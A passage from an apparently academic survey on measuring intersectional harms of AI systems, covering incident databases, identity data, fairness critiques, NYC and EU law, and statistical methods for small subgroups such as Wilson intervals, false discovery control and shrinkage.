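Unlike these experiments, which measure how models respond to invented users, incident databases collect reports of harm to real people. In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model with a fixed rubric to analyse 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identities, with a stated accuracy of 98%. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. They report that harm is amplified up to three times at certain intersections: adolescent girls, lower-class people of color, and upper-class political elites.

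The study's abstract doesn't define amplification, which could refer to several ratios. One possible ratio, which needs only the incident data, divides the number of harmed people in a combined group by the number expected if the attributes were unrelated. Suppose 10% of 1,500 harmed people are adolescents and 40% are female. If age and gender were unrelated, 4% of them, or 60 people, would be adolescent girls. If the reports contain 180, the ratio is three.

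No ratio of this kind is a ratio of harm rates, because the database doesn't count the people whom AI systems affected without harming them. The number of victims from a group who appear in the database is

people exposed × harm rate × share of harms that get reported.

A threefold excess could arise because adolescent girls face three times the risk, because three times as many of them are exposed, or because journalists are three times as likely to cover harm to them. Political elites are also on the list, which suggests that press attention plays some part, although politicians are obvious targets for fake videos too.

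Some incidents get far more coverage than others. The AI Incident Database's *Women and girls* page lists 57 reports about fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school. Its *Minorities* page lists one report about Randal Reid, a Georgia man whom police arrested after a facial-recognition system wrongly matched him to a theft in Louisiana. Bogucka and colleagues counted harmed subjects as well as reports, which keeps the first case from outweighing the second by 57 to 1 but can't correct for incidents that nobody reported.

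*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and pass it to someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report. Small disadvantages at each step multiply. If harms to one group pass each step 80% of the time and harms to another 50% of the time, 33% of the first group's harms reach the database but only 3% of the second's. Under this framework, coverage should be best for dramatic harm to vocal, well-resourced English speakers, and worst for slow or diffuse harm to marginalised or remote populations. For example, slightly worse financial advice given to a Dalit woman for years would almost certainly be missing from the database.

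Evidence about adolescents has similar gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that its sources are mostly in English and favour alarming events over gradual harms such as emotional dependence. None of the incidents includes a child's own account.

Incident reports are more useful for finding kinds of harm that testers have overlooked. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents and found that in most of them, the people harmed had not used the system. The New Jersey students are an example. A developer could compare a model's answers to girls, boys, women and men and never discover that other people were using an image generator to humiliate girls. Measuring the rate of such a harm then requires counting the people exposed to it, broken down by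 the same combinations of attributes.

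## Which identities to record, and what categories leave out

To calculate a harm rate for disabled Dalit women, a tester must know which people in the data are disabled, Dalit and female. People can report their own identities, the tester can guess them from names or writing, or the tester can invent users and assign them identities. Each method introduces its own errors, which usually distort results for combinations of identities more than results for single identities.

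### Where attribute data come from

Asking people is usually the best way to learn how they see themselves, but some won't answer. A Dalit employee who has hidden her caste from colleagues for years has good reason to leave that question blank on a company form. If the people who expect discrimination are the ones who skip the question, the recorded group will be smaller than the real one, and its members may be treated better than those who are missing. Each extra question also reduces the share of people who answer everything. If 80% answer each of three questions, independently of one another, only about 51% will answer all three.

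The form also restricts what people can say. *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single yes-or-no field for disability, which groups neurodivergent people with people who have impaired mobility, although they need different support.

Inferring attributes from names, faces or text is inexpensive and covers people who would not have answered if asked. But some of those people chose not to reveal the information, which is an objection to inferring it. Errors in inferring one attribute also often depend on another. For example, where women customarily take their husbands' surnames, guesses of ethnicity from surnames will tend to be worse for married women than for men, because a woman's married name may not reflect her ethnicity. Inference from text mostly finds people who mention their identity or write in a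 recognisable dialect.

Most of the experiments in earlier sections used synthetic labels, where the tester writes an identity such as "blind Dalit woman" into a prompt. The person is invented, so the label is always correct, but the cue that conveys the identity may be flawed. A biography may be a caricature, for example, and a name may suggest class as well as race. Synthetic labels can show how a model reacts to an identity, but not how often it harms the people who have it.

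### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a chatbot harms 10% of disabled Dalit users and 2% of everyone else, and the four combinations of caste and disability are equally common. A program infers each attribute correctly for 90% of users, and its mistakes are random. Of the users it labels as disabled Dalits, 81% (0.9 × 0.9) really are, so the measured harm rate for that group is 0.81 × 10% + 0.19 × 2% = 8.48%.

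| Group | True harm rate | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled Dalits | 10% | 8.48% |
| Other Dalits | 2% | 2.72% |
| Other disabled people | 2% | 2.72% |
| Neither | 2% | 2.08% |

The overall gap between disabled and other users shrinks by one fifth, from 4 points to 3.2. The interaction shrinks by more than a third, from 8 points to 5.12, because errors in both labels reduce it. A three-way interaction would shrink by almost half.

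Rare attributes make this much worse. If each attribute applies to only 10% of users and the program is still right 90% of the time, each label is wrong for half the people who receive it. Only a quarter of the people labeled both Dalit and disabled are both. The measured harm rate for that group is 4%, while the true rate for disabled Dalits is 10%.

A tester who knows the error rates can undo the shrinkage. In the first example, dividing the measured interaction by 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) gives the true 8 points. The same division also widens the margin of error, so the corrected figure is less certain than it would have been with accurate labels. To learn the program's error rates for each combination, the tester needs reliable identities for at least a sample of users, usually obtained by asking them.

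Errors related to the harm can push the result the other way. Suppose a program identifies second-language writers by their mistakes, and the same mistakes cause the chatbot to misunderstand them. The program will find the writers most likely to get bad answers and miss the fluent ones, so the measured gap may be larger than the real one.

### Merging groups

Even accurate labels can be too coarse. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) tried different groupings on prediction tasks built from US census data, treating Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, as two, or as more than ten. They also compared keeping people recorded as "Other" as a separate group, redistributing them among the remaining groups, and ignoring them.

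None of these ways of handling "Other" is neutral. People in a separate "Other" group may have nothing in common except that the form didn't list their identities. Redistributing them deliberately misclassifies them, which can shrink gaps in the same way as the faulty program above. Ignoring them means the evaluation can't detect harm to them.

Coarser labels sometimes helped in training, plausibly because a model with few examples of a group can learn accidental patterns, and merging similar groups gives it more to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the training labels by experiment as well as by knowledge of the groups, but always evaluating on the finest labels available. If Pacific Islanders are a tenth of a combined Asian and Pacific Islander group, a harm rate of 3% for the whole group could hide rates of 12% for Pacific Islanders and 2% for Asian users. A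 tester can merge fine labels later but can't split coarse ones, so it makes sense to record more detail than the final report will show, as long as this doesn't put people's privacy at risk.

### Where to stop dividing

Someone has to decide when to stop dividing people into finer categories. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation. These options combine into 2,520 groups, which in a survey of 10,000 people would average about four people each.

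The philosopher Kong (2022) presents this as a dilemma in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* A developer who promises equal results for every possible subgroup has to keep dividing until each group is one person. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion groups. Stopping earlier requires choosing which attributes count, which Kong regards as repeating fairness gerrymandering.

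One option is to test only the attributes that discrimination law protects. Kong objects that the law is incomplete and keeps changing, and that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly recent. Kearns and colleagues propose testing only subgroups with enough data, but a group may be small in the data because of the discrimination it faces. For example, a company that never promoted Asian women and drove many of them to leave will have few of them in its staff records.

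Some groups don't appear in the data at all. Kong retells what happens when Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans feminine scholar, goes through an airport body scanner. The officer has to press "male" or "female" before the scan, and the machine flags Costanza-Chock's body as anomalous either way. A tester who wanted the false alarm rate for Black nonbinary passengers would find no such passengers in the scanner's records.

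The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who promises fairness to every subgroup. I think it is less serious for someone looking for harms, because a test of caste, gender and disability can find real harms even though it omits religion, as long as the tester discloses the omission.

Testers can also follow a rule when choosing attributes. Kong describes a company where Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees happened to do badly, and asks whether they need protection in the way Asian women there do, or whether their results are a coincidence. Her question suggests starting with the combinations that known discrimination gives some reason to worry about. Mirsch and colleagues recommend a similar approach, starting with the people whose disadvantage is least visible instead of the attributes that happen to be in the dataset. Any such rule can miss harms because models don't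 always follow the expected pattern. A tester who assumed that disadvantages compound would have looked for a penalty on Black women in GPT-3.5's résumé scores, but the penalty fell on Black men.

### What equal rates leave out

Kong's deeper objection is that subgroup statistics measure the wrong thing. She and many feminist theorists understand intersectionality as being about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together, and think attributes matter only because of those structures. Adding more photographs of darker-skinned women to the training data of the face-analysis services that failed on them might fix the error rates, but it would not change whom technology companies hire or the position of the badly paid workers who collect and label the images. Kong thinks these conditions help explain why the photographs were missing.

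Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. If 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy and an algorithm admits a third of each group, ten white men and one Black woman get in. The department remains as white and male as before. She argues that fairness may require admitting two or all three of the Black women.

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) looked at how far AI researchers share this broader understanding. They reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and intersectionality against six themes from the sociological literature. Almost all (97%) dealt with complexity, which mostly meant having many subgroups. Only 57% engaged with social context and 53% with power, even though a single mention could be enough to count. None of the papers they classed as engineering dealt with power, social context or inequality.

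The sample is small and came from one Google Scholar search, and only one person annotated some of the papers. The review also can't show that leaving power out makes the papers' methods work any worse. A paper on estimating error rates could ignore the history of racism and still estimate them correctly, but it might be wrong about which error rates to estimate and what to do about them.

The usual reply to these critics is that a measurement can reveal a harm without explaining or curing it. The critics rely on measurements too. Kong's case against face analysis starts from the error rates in *Gender Shades*, and her argument about philosophy rests partly on Black people being 13.4% of the US population but only 1.1% of people with philosophy doctorates. Ovalle and colleagues say they don't reject subgroup fairness.

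The objection to equal rates also depends on what is being distributed. Places on a graduate programme are scarce, so a higher rate for one group means fewer places for another, but giving one group correct medical advice doesn't leave less for others. For most of the harms in a safety evaluation, the goal is a low rate for everyone, and equalising the rates by giving men dangerous answers more often would not bring a developer closer to it.

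The critics' case is stronger on what happens after the measurement. Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, ask whether a Black woman whom the police have racially profiled would care that a system's errors are more equal if she has little chance to contest them. A developer who learns that a hiring model rejects too many disabled Dalit women could adjust its scores until the rejection rates match, without ever asking whether the model should be screening applicants at all.

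### The "substantive" alternative

Mirsch and colleagues try to turn this criticism into guidance. They call the comparison of subgroup statistics "formal" intersectional fairness and propose a "substantive" version, which extends an earlier idea of Green's and consists of ten principles, or "desiderata". Several concern attribute data. Developers should treat categories as provisional without abandoning them, and record who defined them and why. They should let people name the identities that matter to them, and give affected communities the power to contest or veto how their data are used. Mirsch and colleagues also say that audits should combine subgroup statistics with case studies, and that sometimes developers should not deploy the system.

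One of their examples is a model that scores job seekers' German and rates Black migrant women as having "low integration potential". A formal audit would compare the scores across subgroups. A substantive audit would also examine whether the job requires standard German, or whether the language test serves to keep certain people out. That issue matters more here, and a table of scores by subgroup could not settle it.

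The proposal is less helpful on how to count. If 500 people describe their identities in their own words, someone still has to choose categories for grouping the answers before calculating a harm rate. Mirsch and colleagues deliberately prescribe no fixed procedure, which makes it hard to tell whether a developer has followed the principles or only cited them.

Vethman and colleagues extracted 206 recommendations from 63 papers, sorted them into five themes, and discussed them with AI experts, including 27 participants in a workshop. The experts found the recommendations valuable but worried that they knew too little to apply them. These discussions are evidence of what practitioners think, but they don't establish whether following the recommendations would reduce harm.

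### What the law requires

New York City is unusual in requiring results for combined identities. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* lets an employer use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The auditor must then divide each group's rate by that of the most-selected group to get its impact ratio, so the audit compares groups defined by both race and sex, which the court in *DeGraffenreid* would not allow.

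The requirement doesn't cover disability, age or caste. Auditors may also leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still report its selection rate. The published summary must state how many people's race or ethnicity is unknown, according to the law firm Seyfarth, so readers can see how much the missing answers could matter. The law doesn't require any specific action in response to an audit's results, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

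US federal policy has moved away from this kind of testing. Disparate impact is the legal doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even without proof of intent. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. According to the order, the doctrine pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Supporters answer that without it, an employer can keep using a test that needlessly excludes a group as long as nobody can prove intent. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact suits against employers, because the order can't repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which provides for those claims.

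In the European Union, the main question is whether testers may legally use the data. Data-protection law sets stricter rules for "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A single-axis comparison of women with men is therefore easier to run than a comparison of disabled women with other women, because only the second needs special-category data.

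The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Previously, the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems, such as some hiring systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias, but the amendment states that the extended permission creates no such duty for anyone else. Article 4a doesn't mention combinations of attributes.

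The National Law Review reports that in January the EU's data-protection bodies recommended keeping such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. The final text uses the words "strictly necessary" and sets six conditions. A tester must have no effective alternative, including synthetic or anonymised data, and must record why. The tester must also keep the data under strong security, restrict their re-use, control who sees them and give no other party access. The tester must delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

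These conditions protect people who have good reason to fear a list of their ethnicities and illnesses, but they make small subgroups harder to study. Two companies with 40 disabled Roma users each apparently couldn't pool their records to get a usable sample. A company that has fixed a bias and deleted the data would have to collect it again to check whether its next model has the same bias.

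## Estimating harm rates in small subgroups

Even with accurate identity data and permission to use them, a tester may have too few people in a subgroup to learn anything about it. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from American hospital records of people with diabetes. The test set has 5,000 patients, including 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Two genders, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories make 32 subgroups, of which eight have fewer than ten patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. Testers tend to leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category.

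### How many cases a rate needs

Suppose a system harms none of the six Hispanic women over 80 in a test. If the true harm rate for such women were p, the chance of seeing no harm in six cases would be (1 − p)⁶, which falls to 5% when p is 39%. At the usual 95% confidence level, six cases without harm are therefore compatible with a system that harms almost two in five such women. To rule out a harm rate above 1%, the tester would need 299 cases without harm.

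Estimating a rate p to within a margin e takes about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e² cases. For a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 456 cases. Hispanic women over 80 make up 0.12% of the patients, so a tester who drew patients at random would need about 380,000 to find 456 such women. Recruiting the women directly would take far fewer people, if the tester could find them and they agreed to take part.

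Estimating an interaction takes even more data. With four equal groups, every person counts towards each main effect, but the interaction combines the errors of four separate rates, and its margin of error is twice as large as a main effect's. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people if it is as large as a main effect, and 16 times as many if it is half as large.

The textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails for very small groups. With no harms in six cases, it is zero, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. The Wilson interval, an alternative, runs from 0 to 39% for the same data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate, based on simulated AI evaluations with fewer than 100 cases. In the simulations, bootstrap intervals, which are calculated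 by repeatedly resampling the data, were too narrow in nearly every setting. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

With so little data, the verdict depends on the burden of proof. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, contrast an "optimist", who treats a model as fair until the data show otherwise, with a "pessimist", who wants evidence that it works well enough for every group. Suppose the highest acceptable harm rate is 5%. The optimist would pass the model on the six women even if it had harmed one of them, because chance could easily explain one harm. The pessimist would not pass it even with no harms. (Himmelreich and colleagues use the textbook margin in their formula, which would pass it by mistake.)

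The optimist's rule gives developers an incentive to test few people. The pessimist's rule avoids this but requires at least 59 cases per group, all without harm. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups that a European audit might have to cover, even when age is excluded. At 59 people per subgroup, the audit would need about 153,000 people, divided evenly among the subgroups.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest group in which any result could count as evidence of discrimination. If a system refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten provides such evidence only if at least nine are refused. If it refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all refused, because a fair system would refuse 35 people in a row 2.5% of the time.

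Their method applies a standard large-sample test when there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it applies a Bayesian test, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the rate. By default, the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This prior works poorly for rare harms. If the overall harm rate is 2%, the default test flags a group of six people after a single harm, although a fair system would harm at least one of six people 11% of the time. Testers can avoid this by choosing a prior that reflects how rare the harm is.

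### False alarms and the worst-looking group

A tester who checks each of the 32 subgroups at the 5% significance level will probably raise a false alarm even if the system treats everyone equally. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. With 2,592 subgroups, the tester would get about 130 false alarms on average.

The size of the gaps is misleading too. Suppose each of the 32 groups has 25 members and a true harm rate of 5%. By chance, some groups will have no harms and others three or four. The highest observed rate will be about 16% on average, more than three times the true rate. The reported rate for the "worst-off subgroup" therefore overstates the harm unless the tester corrects for having picked the highest rate or measures that group again with new data. The same caution applies to *meval* (2025), a toolbox that selects the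 most "interesting" subgroups to display based on the size and significance of their gaps.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of group differences all have this upward bias, including the gap between the best and worst groups. For one summary, the variance between groups, the bias has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

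Suppose a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups is zero, but sampling alone would give their observed accuracies a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance. For bootstrap intervals, they subtract almost twice the sampling variance, because resampling adds a second round of noise. In 1,000 simulations of this example, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true value, while the corrected one did 99.7% of the time.

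The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict income from American census records. The uncorrected measure showed clear differences by race and by age in the share of high earners the model identified. After the correction, the data were compatible with no differences. The corrected variance is a useful first check on whether there are differences to explain, but it doesn't identify which group is worse off.

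To decide which groups to flag, a tester has to adjust for the number of tests. The simplest adjustment, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by that number. With 32 groups, a tester flags a group only if its p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The stricter threshold also widens the margin of error, so keeping a margin of 2 points around a rate of 5% would take about 1,190 people per group instead of 456.

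Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that wrongly flagging a group does less damage than wrongly declaring it safe, so for flagging they limit only the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each group's p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real gap. With 32 groups and a 10% limit, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and so on, up to 0.10. The tester finds the last p-value that is below its threshold, then flags that group and all the groups before it.

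Cherian and Candès applied this to 6,781 records from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Earlier work had found more false positives among Black defendants than among white defendants. Cherian and Candès looked at combinations of race, sex and age, and flagged nearly every group under 25 for a false positive rate at least 5 points above average. They traced the disparity among Black defendants to the younger ones.

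One way to declare groups safe is to calculate simultaneous intervals, which hold for every listed group at once. A program resamples the test data hundreds of times. Each time, it scales every group's error for the group's size and records the largest. A margin that covers this largest error in 95% of the resamples covers all the groups together. Women over 80 are also women, so the errors for the two groups tend to rise and fall together. Because this method accounts for such overlaps, its intervals can be narrower than those from Bonferroni's method, which ignores them.

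The method still can't give precise estimates for the smallest groups. In the version Cherian and Candès recommend, once a group is below about 1% of the data, halving its size makes its margin four times as wide. The margin for Hispanic women over 80 would be about 70 times the margin for a group of 50 patients. The guarantee also holds only approximately in small samples. In simulations with 100 to 400 cases, intervals that should have all held at once 90% of the time did so 81% to 87% of the time. The problem is harder when a tester lets an algorithm search for groups that nobody listed in advance.

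### Partial pooling

Multiple-testing corrections prevent false alarms but add no information about the six women. Partial pooling adds some by borrowing from other groups. It moves each group's observed rate towards an average and moves the smallest groups furthest, which statisticians call shrinkage. The simplest formula is

estimate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, with w = n / (n + λ),

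where n is the size of the group and λ sets the strength of the pull. *MESD* (2026) uses this formula to compare the stability of a model's explanations across intersectional groups, with a λ that the user chooses. Empirical Bayes methods calculate λ from the data, by dividing the variance of individual outcomes by the variance of the true rates between groups. If the overall harm rate is 5% and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, λ is about 53:

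| Group size | Harms | Observed rate | Weight w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 0.10 | 6.2% |
| 25 | 4 | 16.0% | 0.32 | 8.5% |
| 620 | 62 | 10.0% | 0.92 | 9.6% |

The estimate for a small group is deliberately biased. If the system really harms 16.7% of the people in the group of six, the estimate of 6.2% is far too low. But the average error across all groups falls, because most extreme rates in tiny groups are due to chance.

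The overall rate is a poor target when harm depends strongly on, say, age. Health researchers who study intersectional groups often use a multilevel model known as MAIHDA, which pulls each group towards the sum of its separate effects instead:

log-odds of harm = baseline + gender effect + age effect + ethnicity effect + u.

The last term, u, is the group's interaction, measured in log-odds rather than percentage points. The model treats the values of u as following a bell curve around zero and estimates the curve's width. A narrow curve pulls the groups' estimated rates strongly towards the additive prediction. The Bayesian version also gives a range of plausible rates for every group.

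*Intersectionality and benefit receipt* applies a Bayesian model of this kind to 180 combinations of gender, age, migration background and education, and cites fewer false positives for small groups as one reason. Researchers can apply the same kind of model to the raters who label outputs.

*Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* compared several ways of estimating each group's rate in a simulation with 192 combinations of attributes. With about 260 people per group, nearly all the methods that allowed for interactions were accurate and outperformed a model with main effects only. In small samples, the main-effects model was more accurate than every method except MAIHDA. When groups are tiny, adding up single-axis results can therefore give a better estimate than measuring each group separately.

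Drug companies sometimes run two identical large trials, which gives researchers a rare chance to check shrinkage against new data. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from such pairs that shrinkage estimates can predict better than standard ones. It distinguishes "global" models, which include all the attributes together, from "one-way" models, which pool groups along one attribute at a time and give no estimate for a combination of attributes.

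### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues combine pooling with automatic selection of the effects that matter. They start from the observed rate in each of the 32 groups and predict it as

rate for group a = θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

Each feature φ is 1 if it describes the group and 0 if it doesn't. There are ten features for single attributes (two genders, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories) and 32 for the exact combinations. The prediction for Hispanic women over 80 adds the coefficients for "female", "over 80" and "Hispanic" to a coefficient used only for that combination, which lets the model include an interaction.

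With 42 coefficients and only 32 rates, the model could fit any data perfectly and would learn nothing. Herlihy and colleagues therefore choose the coefficients that minimise

Σ (nₐ/σ²) × (predicted rate − observed rate)² + λ × Σ |θ|.

The first sum measures how badly the predictions fit, and gives a group of 600 a hundred times the weight of a group of six. The second is a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero unless they improve the fit enough. The method returns each group's separate estimate if λ is zero, and gives every group the same average if λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by tenfold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model on nine-tenths of the data and testing it on the rest. They also add each group's averages for clinical facts, such as the number of earlier hospital visits, as features.

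Lasso estimates are biased by design, so ordinary intervals around them would be too narrow. The researchers instead select features with the lasso, then refit the model with a second regression that penalises only the features the lasso left out. They repeat both stages on resampled errors to get the interval.

To measure accuracy, the researchers trained a model to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, which gave them the true result for every group. They then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions and estimated six measures for each group, including the selection rate and the false negative rate. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than separate estimates, with the largest improvement in groups of 25 or fewer. Two older shrinkage methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, did about as well.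 Structured regression was usually slightly better than empirical Bayes in small groups and slightly worse in large ones.

The gain in certainty was smaller. The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and they were up to 20% narrower than those of separate estimates. Making the separate estimates' intervals 20% narrower would take data from about 56% more people. For Hispanic women over 80, that would mean nine or ten patients instead of six.

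### Testing whether main effects are enough

Herlihy and colleagues also use regression to test for interactions. They fit one model with only main effects and another that adds interactions, then use an F-test to check whether the interactions improve the fit by more than chance would explain. If they don't, there is no evidence in the data for going beyond the additive prediction.

The test was tried on four artificial datasets built for the purpose. It correctly detected an interaction between age and race in the one dataset that had it (p = 0.002) and found none in two others. In the fourth, results depended only on the number of diagnoses, yet the test for an age–race interaction was highly significant (p < 0.001). Three datasets without an interaction are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but the one false positive is a reason to confirm a positive result with new data.

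Their second example uses recordings of Black and white Americans transcribed by five commercial speech-recognition systems. The data contain 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers, so a few unusual speakers with many snippets each can look like a pattern in a whole group. The researchers found an interaction between race and gender when they treated every snippet as independent (p < 0.001). The interaction was no longer significant after they averaged the errors for each speaker, although race and gender still had separate effects. They conclude that the evidence supports additive harm but doesn't rule out an interaction.

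When groups are small, a non-significant test result is weak evidence that they are treated equally. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between groups in the false negative rate. They attribute this to a shortage of data rather than to equal treatment, since only patients who returned to hospital count towards that rate.

### How pooling can hide a real interaction

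Shrinkage reduces false alarms by assuming that most groups are ordinary, which makes an unusual group harder to detect. In structured regression, the penalty shrinks a group's own coefficient more when the group is small. If the other coefficients are fixed and a group's observed rate differs from their prediction by d, the group's coefficient is d − λσ²/(2n), or zero if d is smaller than λσ²/(2n). If a group of 600 has to deviate by more than half a point to get a nonzero coefficient, a group of six has to deviate by more than 50 points.

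Summary statistics can also hide an interaction. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* describes 384 groups, all but one of which fit the additive prediction. Suppose the prediction is 5% for every group and the exceptional group has a harm rate of 13%. The standard deviation across the 384 groups from this 8-point interaction is only 0.4 points, so an analyst would conclude that interactions hardly matter. Shrinkage with that standard deviation would also be severe. If the exceptional group had 100 members and 13 came to harm, the simple formula above would estimate its rate at 5.3%.

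Looking at the groups one by one, as the tutorial recommends, helps, but a high count in one group can still be due to chance. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of 13 or more harms among 100 people is about 0.15%. Among 384 groups, though, chance would produce at least one such result in about four audits out of ten. The tester can't tell from these data whether the group is really at risk, and the result would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The remedy is to test a new sample of that group alone. With only one test to run, another 100 people would give a roughly three-in-four chance of confirming a true rate of 13%.

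A tester should therefore report the pooled estimate alongside the raw count and its interval. The pooled estimate is the better guess for most groups, and the raw count shows which groups to examine further.

### What generated test cases can supply

Testers of generative models can avoid part of this problem because, unlike a hospital limited to its own patients, they can generate as many cases as they need. They can write 456 prompts from the perspective of Hispanic women over 80 as easily as from that of any other group. Covering all 32 groups this way would take 14,592 prompts, which is few enough to run that the number of outputs is rarely the limit.

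The number of independent cases is a different matter. Suppose a tester writes 50 prompts for one subgroup and collects 20 answers to each. The 1,000 answers are not worth 1,000 people, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. If m is the number of answers per prompt and r is the correlation between them, the effective sample size is

total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 95 independent ones, and unlimited repetition couldn't raise that number above 100. Repeating a prompt shows how often the model fails on that prompt, but new prompts are needed to learn how it treats the rest of the group.

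According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that margins of error can more than triple when the analysis accounts for repeated samples of an item. A tester who ignored a threefold difference would in effect claim nine times as much data as the test contained.

Variety among the prompts matters for the same reason. If all 456 prompts share one biography, the tester has studied only one invented woman, and incidental details of her biography can sway the results, as they apparently did for Llama 3 in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. If a model writes the prompts, they may also repeat a narrow idea of how a disabled Dalit woman talks. Real conversations would correct this, but few are available from small groups.

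Multilevel models suit such data because answers are nested within prompts, and prompts within groups. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides software for Bayesian models of this kind. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore the nesting can find differences between AI models that aren't real. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, found that multilevel models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and estimated uncertainty more efficiently, but relied on more assumptions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a multilevel model to decide when to stop sampling, so that more of the budget goes to prompts with variable results.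 These four works concern scores on benchmarks and tasks. Their methods should carry over to identity groups, but this is an inference that none of them tested.

Generating whole records of people is riskier than generating prompts. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator on a real test set, uses it to produce many artificial members of a small subgroup, and tests the model on those. On tables of data such as census records, this method estimated performance on small groups more accurately than using the real records alone. The researchers acknowledge that the generator adds no new information. It fills the gaps with relationships it learned from everyone else, so it is another form of pooling. If older Black women differ from other people in a way that the few real records barely show, the artificial records will probably miss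 it. The researchers use the disagreement between several generators as a margin of error, but generators trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

### Stretching human labels

Paying experts to label harmful outputs is expensive. An LLM judge can score every output, but its errors may be systematic. Arawjo adapts prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge. Suppose the judge marks 4% of 1,000 answers to one subgroup as harmful. People then label a random 100 of those answers and find seven harmful, while the judge had marked four of the same 100. In its simplest form, the method adds the difference of 3 percentage points to the judge's overall rate, giving 7%.

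The benefit depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. If ρ is the correlation between them, each human label is worth about

1 / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labelled share)) labels.

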